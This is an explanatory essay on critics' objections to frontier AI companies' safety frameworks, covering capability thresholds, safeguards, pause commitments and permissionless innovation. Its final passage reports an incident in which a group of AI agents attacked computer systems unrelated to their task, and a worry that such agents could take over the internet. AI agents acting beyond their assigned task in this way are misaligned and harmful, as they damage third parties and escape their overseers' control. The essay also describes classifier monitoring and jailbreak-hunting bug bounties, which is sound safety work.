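# Accelerationist and Techno-Optimist Objections to AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

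## The frameworks, their critics and what is in dispute

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its most advanced models for, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and most of the leading American developers now have one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires them by law for large developers, and New York and Illinois have taken up similar schemes.

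The critics include venture capitalists, libertarian policy scholars, people who want AI models released openly, and effective accelerationists, who hold that technological growth is good in itself and want to speed it up. Broadly, they think the frameworks, or the laws and alarm surrounding them, hold back a useful technology because of dangers that nobody has shown to be real. But they don't all object to the same thing, and treating their objections as the same causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

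### How a framework works

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file has a copy of the model. A developer can keep the model closed by withholding the file and letting people use the model only through an online service, or make it open-weight by publishing the file for anyone to download, run and modify.

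A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, for example in biology or hacking, at which a framework calls for extra protections, called safeguards. Some safeguards address misuse by users, for example by blocking or monitoring for harmful requests, and others protect the model's weights from theft.

Together, these make a rule of the form "if the model can do X, apply Y". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives a simple example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it. In his fuller version, the developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain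 the weights. The rule adds no requirements for models without this ability.

The weights have a separate condition because anyone who has them may be able to undo the model's training to refuse. This is a particular problem for open-weight release, which makes the weights available to everyone.

Finding out whether a model can do X is harder than writing the rule. Ideally, developers would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. They reason that a model that fails the easy test would also fail at the real task. If the model passes, the developer can no longer rule the danger out, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

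According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Much of the dispute over "speculative" risk is about how a company should respond to such a result.

### Where the frameworks came from

The general idea behind these frameworks comes from METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic describes the most notable part of its policy as a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with their own frameworks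 by mid-2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the same set of commitments. According to the UK government's announcement, they promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published as of December 2025. They belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, the start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

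METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that signed in Seoul but had still published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, still found no framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. The practice is therefore largely American, with a conspicuous gap in China that critics worried about international competition emphasize.

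Companies may also fail to keep the commitments they publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, cited research showing that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

The frameworks keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complain that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Objections therefore need to be dated, because a critic who attacks a framework for threatening to halt development may be attacking a sentence that the company has since rewritten.

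METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented such policies as something that should appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the dangerous abilities never appear, development continues, and developers have had to do little more than run the tests.

Sceptics may object to voluntary frameworks partly because they could lead to regulation. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, did not mean them as a substitute for regulation, and hoped they would serve as practice for standards, audits and law. Karnofsky likewise counted building consensus around a possible framework for regulation among their benefits. Critics who see a voluntary framework as the first draft of a statute are therefore reading its designers correctly, though this does not settle whether the statute would be a bad one.

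METR also admitted that tests for catastrophic abilities were very new and might constantly raise false alarms, and that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Critics now make both objections.

### The critics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape online in 2022. Its founding document is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos (the pen name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and a co-author called bayeslord published that July. They argue from thermodynamics to economics, concluding that many competing experiments will find the uses of a new technology better than planners can, and that over-regulation slows progress by suppressing variety.

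The best-known investor among the critics is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), his firm's summary, presents the essay as a case for letting the free market decide AI's future. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October and opens with the claim, which he repeats in several forms, that "we are being lied to" about technology. Techno-optimism here means the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress.

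David Sacks, another venture capitalist, brought a related position into government as the White House's AI czar. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that cover them to their own advantage.

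Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the main libertarian scholar in the debate. He is known for the doctrine of permissionless innovation, the idea that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict an activity that could cause serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. Thierer is concerned with what governments do, and a company that decides to be careful with its own product does not obviously conflict with his doctrine.

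Advocates of open models worry more about who ends up controlling AI than about slower progress. They include Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing such models, and Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free. Howard argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that strict licensing and surveillance of model development would concentrate power in a few hands. Someone can hold this view without sharing Andreessen's confidence in markets.

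The camps also disagree about testing. Hugging Face's policy staff have long supported documenting and evaluating models as part of responsible release. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, wrote a framework under which it would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Andreessen's manifesto contains nothing comparable. Its list of hostile ideas, which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces, includes "existential risk", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

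Doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe does not make someone an accelerationist, because a person can think the risk is speculative and still want AI companies regulated. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares a text by Andreessen with one from a group that fears human extinction and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of present-day AI. Like Andreessen, critical scholars such as those at the institute reject speculation about far-off catastrophe, but they favour regulation. Because the comparison uses only one text for each camp, it is better evidence about Andreessen than about accelerationists in general, though the point about the critical scholars stands.

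### What the objections target

An objection in this debate may concern a company's own framework, a law that requires or copies such frameworks, or public warnings about AI. These need separate answers. If a critic shows that a licensing law would crush small firms, that is a serious point against the law, but it doesn't weaken the case for a company testing its own model before selling it. Similarly, even if a chief executive's warnings are insincere, his company's threshold for biological weapons might still be in the right place.

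A company's framework binds only that company, and a rival that thinks it foolish can ignore it. Laws remove that choice, to varying degrees. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but lets the company define its own thresholds. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. Licensing would go much further, requiring government permission before a company developed or released a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review that runs to June 2026, found that the more demanding state bills have failed. The ones that became law are modest and mirror what the industry was already doing.

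Public warnings are different again, since they oblige nobody to do anything. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes and rejects the cynical readings of such warnings, which hold that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that would shut out competitors.

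Much accelerationist writing is about laws and warnings, and some of it predates the frameworks. Jezos and bayeslord complained of over-regulation and fear-mongering fourteen months before the first framework existed. Andreessen's June 2023 essay also came before the frameworks. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. His October manifesto is harder to classify, because it came out a month after Anthropic's policy and its phrase "risk management" fairly describes what a framework does. But Andreessen disputes no particular test or threshold in it. Sacks's charge against Anthropic concerns fear and regulation.

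The same holds for the most recent wave of criticism, which followed an Anthropic employee's widely read resignation in September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These include the claims that effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work) is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law can substitute for regulation. "Doomer" is the critics' pejorative for people who think AI may cause extinction or something comparable. Only the attacks on METR, which helped to design the frameworks, come close to addressing the frameworks themselves. Johnston opposes this campaign and selected accounts that were taking part in it, so his collection shows what these critics argue but not how many people agree with them.

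The critics' targets do appear together in practice. This November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out the dangers of AI, then proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps the company had taken towards them. A reader can accept one part of the essay and reject the others, although the combination looks like confirmation to a critic who suspects a single strategy.

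These are the main objections, with the target that each one fits best.

| Objection | Main target |
|---|---|
| Tests, safeguards and pauses delay benefits, medical ones included, that are worth more than the harm they prevent. | Company frameworks, laws and warnings alike |
| Capability thresholds guard against catastrophes that nobody has shown to be likely. | Company frameworks and warnings |
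| Safeguards that depend on controlling the weights leave no room for open-weight models. | Company frameworks, and laws that copy them |
| Rules that follow the largest developers' habits burden smaller rivals and entrench the large firms. | Laws, and warnings as a way of getting them |
| Voluntary frameworks prepare the ground for government licensing. | Laws |
| Restraint by American companies, chosen or compelled, hands an advantage to China. | Company frameworks and laws |

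## What the frameworks require

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all follow the if-then pattern. They differ over which abilities require protections and, more importantly for their critics, over what happens when those protections aren't ready.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI is replacing its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the document fitted the models it was building. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since.

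| Company | Risk areas | A biological threshold | Who decides | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making a catastrophic weapon | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and release, but it promises to do so only in certain competitive situations |
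| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Meaningful help to novices in making a known biological or chemical threat | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Release at the High level, development too at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Internal governance bodies | Either one, at the company's discretion |
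| Meta (February 2025) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario (High), or being the thing that makes it possible (Critical) | Senior leadership | Release at High, development at Critical |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Answering one in twenty or more of a set of forbidden questions | Staff whom the company makes responsible for each risk | Release |

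The biological thresholds measure different things. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For its second, higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates matter for the common objection that a new model adds little to what people can already do. Under a 2021 baseline, a model can cross the threshold even if several rivals already offer the same help. Meta's Critical level, by contrast, applies only if the model *uniquely* enables the attack. xAI's numerical threshold measures how well the protections work, so a very capable model passes if it reliably refuses.

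The safeguards vary by developer. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each threshold and, before release, wants an internal case that its protections against misuse are good enough. Meta restricts a model it rates High risk to a small research team until it reduces the risk. xAI filters out requests for dangerous biological and chemical information.

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, the area where OpenAI's framework has recently mattered most, but it has an elaborate one for automated research. Anthropic counts that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is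 ninefold, so a company progressing at double speed would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold.

### From a biology test to a published report

If Anthropic trains a model that might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, it must first find out what the model can do, but it can choose the tests. In October 2024 it stopped specifying the tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often, and instead asked its staff to make an overall case that a model was far enough from the capability threshold.

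Testers have to try hard to draw out the ability they are testing for, since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's changelog that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Worrying results can be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution.

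Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check requests and answers for signs of weapons work and can block an answer while the model is still writing it. Other programs review conversations afterwards. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described having a small model scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Vetted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need, can get exemptions. Anthropic also has controls against theft of the model's weights. It promises to keep protections at least this strong, so if a new model reached the same threshold today, Anthropic would not have to delay it to build them.

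The company also has to check that the classifiers work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's protections. Anthropic compared the system's results with those of the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, in which it paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Its goal was for the system to match or beat the combined efforts of hundreds of participants by January 2027, and it marked the goal complete in October. Anthropic assessed the result itself, though against a test that it could have failed.

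The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approves the relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Company experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. If a model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company has to publish an analysis of its risks without waiting for the next report.

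Anthropic's framework requires the company to explain in each report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Critics who accuse the frameworks of counting only harms are wrong about this one, although Anthropic makes the comparison itself and gives no formula for it.

The public version leaves out sensitive material, but at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than fifty pages on the danger of misaligned AI systems alone, including a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment. OpenAI's process is similar. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the company publishes its findings with each frontier release.

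The novel-weapons threshold concerns a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists to make a weapon whose effects might match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security at roughly level 4 on the RAND Corporation's scale, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It could therefore follow its policy fully and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

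### When development has to stop

OpenAI's framework has fairly distinct rules for release and training. If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI can't release it until the safeguards are sufficient. If it reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) had a comparable rule, based on risk scores that took safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

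The first known use of the Critical level came this summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it paused some of the work. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had this ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

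OpenAI could still release Astra after the finding, but only once it had strengthened its safeguards. The company had also begun to monitor the model's output continuously, which required roughly 20% more computing, according to Constantin. A Critical finding therefore delays a release until the company meets certain conditions, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly it can meet them.

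Anthropic's commitment has changed much more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the pause Anthropic promised in 2023 covered both development and deployment. The October 2024 version loosened many details but kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise.

Anthropic argues, as accelerationists long have, that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

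Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same strong case about its own. Anthropic must then match their protections, and delay until it does.

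This leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies arrive at about the same time and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

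According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and Anthropic has not published all the forecasts behind this one.

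An outside review by the nonprofit METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Meeting it triggered a set of plans, not a halt to development. The plans include ambitious security research and logging all critical AI development work so that AI can search the logs for threats. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in November.

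Later that month Anthropic's chief executive announced delays and a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on improving its successors. He presented these steps as voluntary, and the waiting period is not in version 3.4. Anthropic's most visible restraint this autumn has therefore been at its managers' discretion. The company had made that discretion explicit in April, when it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

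None of this means that Anthropic supports a general halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Andreessen could agree with that sentence but not with the next, in which Amodei argues for slowing down.

Google DeepMind also softened its wording. In 2024 it wrote that, if protections weren't ready in time, it *would* pause deployment or development or take other steps to the same end. By 2025, it wrote that its response *may* involve a pause. Meta committed in its 2025 text to stopping at Critical, though that commitment may be among the pledges that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weakened or dropped.

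### If a rival is less careful

Anthropic has always left itself room to relax its restrictions if a competitor behaved recklessly, and the conditions for doing so have broadened. In 2023 it could imagine loosening them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

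The current policy describes its predecessor as having applied "without regard to" what other developers did. This is a fair description of the main commitment, but it omits the footnote, which made an exception based on rivals' behaviour. In 2026, rivals' behaviour became central to the policy.

Anthropic's framework sets extra requirements if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk others already impose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and the company must disclose how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

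In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described this as the provision drawing the most attention. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

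Google DeepMind's version is vaguer. Since February 2025 the company has warned that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

None of these clauses is limited to American rivals, so a Chinese release could trigger OpenAI's. The criticism that the frameworks make American companies hold back whatever happens abroad therefore fits Anthropic's 2023 policy better than the current texts. People worried about AI risk have the opposite complaint. The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for example, found the 2025 text better organised than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

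### Who is bound, and who can change the rules

No company can bind another through its framework, and none of the five frameworks makes release depend on an outsider's permission. Anthropic's external review comes closest. If a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut important material from the public Risk Report, at least one independent reviewer must see the fuller version and comment on it publicly. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. But the reviewer has no veto, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report, so they may well be published after the model is in use.

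Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Critics who suspect that voluntary frameworks lead towards licensing can fairly cite this passage. But Anthropic also asks there for an effort to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and the passage doesn't give anyone the power to make these decisions now.

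A company can rewrite its own framework quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late under a three-month schedule, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it dropped the requirement that those protections stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats in question didn't depend on such thefts. That may well be right, but if the rule had been set externally, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone outside the company to change it.

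Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. Under the revised definition, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace was steady or slowing because of other factors. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define.

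Companies have also tightened their rules. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of that kind. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. That could affect development more than the 2025 text, under which only a Critical finding affects it.

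Some firms now address their legal obligations in a document separate from their voluntary safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers compliance with California's and the European Union's rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately. An objection to the legal requirements may therefore not apply to the voluntary framework.

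The critics' main charges compare with the texts as follows.

| What critics say the frameworks do | What is in the texts |
|---|---|
| Stop AI development | OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has suitable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026 and now promises delay only in narrow circumstances. |
| Act on dangers nobody has shown to exist | The companies test for specific abilities, but OpenAI acted when it could not rule an ability out, and Anthropic can count progress it merely expects. |
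| Ignore the benefits of AI | Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. |
| Shut out open-weight models | No company restricts anyone else's releases. Safeguards that depend on keeping the weights secure are hard to combine with publishing them. |
| Burden smaller competitors | Each framework binds only the company that wrote it. Anthropic's proposals for the industry include sparing small developers. |
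| Amount to licensing | No outside body has to approve a release. Anthropic does recommend that third parties judge developers' safety arguments. |
| Make American firms hold back while rivals race ahead | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promises to delay lapse or never apply in a close race with careless rivals. |

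## Permissionless innovation and voluntary restraint

Libertarian critics of AI rules rely heavily on permissionless innovation, Adam Thierer's doctrine that the law should allow new technology by default. The doctrine is a good argument for releasing most products, but a poor one for a few. It also gives critics little basis for objecting when a company voluntarily holds back its own model.

### The doctrine and its opposite

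Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* set out the doctrine, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop an experiment. The government may step in beforehand only if someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

Thierer contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that governments should restrict an innovation until its developers can prove it harmless. Hardly anything could pass that test, and many defenders of precaution ask for less. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Someone can accept this and still want some evidence of a threat and a remedy whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

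Thierer also leaves some room for precaution, where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He and the Rio signatories therefore disagree over catastrophes that would be irreversible but whose probability is unknown. Unlike the signatories, Thierer wants someone to show that the harm is likely before the government acts. Most of the dangers in the AI companies' frameworks are uncertain in this way.

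In his papers on AI for the R Street Institute, Thierer opposes licensing and a general pause in development. He prefers what he calls soft law, meaning industry standards, professional codes and voluntary good practice. For harms that happen anyway, he relies on the courts, consumer-protection agencies and regulators' existing powers to recall defective products.

### What the early internet can show

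Thierer's main historical example is the commercial internet of the 1990s. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which held that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Nobody needed a licence to start a search engine or an online bookshop. Most of the new companies failed, but a few grew into some of the largest in the world.

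This is good evidence that officials can't pick out the valuable uses of a technology in advance. In 1995, an official would have had sensible reasons to refuse to approve auctions between strangers who would post each other cheques. The same evidence gives weaker support to the claim that light regulation caused the American success, because the United States also had plentiful venture capital, a huge market with one main language, and decades of public research funding, which had paid for the network's early development.

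The example also doesn't support Thierer's reliance on the courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most liability for what their users post, so internet companies, besides being free to launch, had less to fear from lawsuits than newspapers did. Their success can't show that liability is enough to keep a new technology safe.

Most of the early internet's harms could also be repaired. Strong encryption came closer to an irreversible release. The US government treated it as a munition and restricted its export, but Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991, and nobody could recall it. The government largely dropped the controls around 2000, and encryption now protects ordinary online shopping. So an irreversible release can turn out well, but encryption mainly helps people defend themselves, which is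 not true of instructions for making a weapon.

### The argument step by step

Thierer's case, applied to AI, runs roughly as follows.

1. People can't reliably foresee the harms of a new technology.
2. Early rules block benefits that nobody has seen yet.
3. Liability and later correction can deal with the harms that do occur.
4. Developers should therefore be free to release by default.

The argument for permissionless innovation works well for a faulty product, such as an AI bookkeeping program that gets some customers' taxes wrong. The developer probably couldn't have predicted the particular error, and a regulator would hardly have done better. A year of compulsory testing would have delayed the program for every customer it served correctly. Once the error is discovered, the harmed customers can sue, the developer can fix the program, and competitors can learn from the mistake.

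Our poor foresight is not a reason to release a model that could help someone make and spread a dangerous pathogen. People who can't foresee harms can't be confident that the harms will be small, and they can't count on a mild first accident to teach them. Developers have also foreseen this harm to some extent, since they name it in their frameworks and can test for some of the steps towards it.

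Restrictions still cause a loss of unseen benefits, but how much is lost depends on the restriction. A classifier that blocks help with weapons does not affect uses such as bookkeeping, although it may turn away a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. Withholding the whole model causes a far greater loss, some of which is irreversible if a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

The argument is weakest on liability. A court can't compensate the dead, and it may never discover who released a pathogen or whether a model helped. Even if it does, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets could cause $100 billion in harm, and a safeguard would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society (1% of $100 billion), but it saves the company only $10 million in expected damages (1% of $1 billion). A company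 that cared only about money wouldn't pay more than $10 million for it.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for small companies, which supporters of permissionless innovation most want to protect. The government could make developers buy insurance, but that would itself be a rule imposed before any harm.

If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model after publishing its weights, the developer can issue a corrected version, but the old copies remain and nobody has to switch. A regulator can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded the way it can recall a car. Liability is also harder to apply, since the developer, the person who removed the model's refusals and the person who misused it may be strangers in different countries.

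Still, an irreversible release does no harm if the model has no dangerous abilities. The developer has to find out whether it has any before publishing, so even a firm believer in open release has a reason to test first.

Release is therefore a sensible default for most AI products, with exceptions for a few dangerous abilities. Capability thresholds roughly follow this rule, but they are hard to apply when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections because they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous ability. This approach requires evidence that a model is safe, rather than evidence that it is dangerous. Thierer objects to this kind of precaution, at least when governments demand it.

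### Companies that restrain themselves

No government demanded restraint in those cases, and a company that delays its own model is using the same freedom as one that releases immediately. The soft law that Thierer recommends includes voluntary standards, so a company's own safety framework is closer to what he supports than to what he attacks.

He could still object to the outlook behind it. His book is partly about attitudes, and he argues that planning for every worst case prevents many of the best cases. A company can make that mistake with its own products. But a critic who says so is claiming that the company misjudged a risk, and has to support that claim by discussing the model and the test rather than by citing a principle about permission.

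Published frameworks may even strengthen the remedies Thierer prefers. If a company promises a safeguard and doesn't apply it, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it for deceiving customers, and an injured person can cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. But a company worried about such cases has a reason to promise less.

The doctrine of permissionless innovation has more force when companies agree to restrain one another or ask the government to restrain them all. Both proposals came up in September 2026.

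### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

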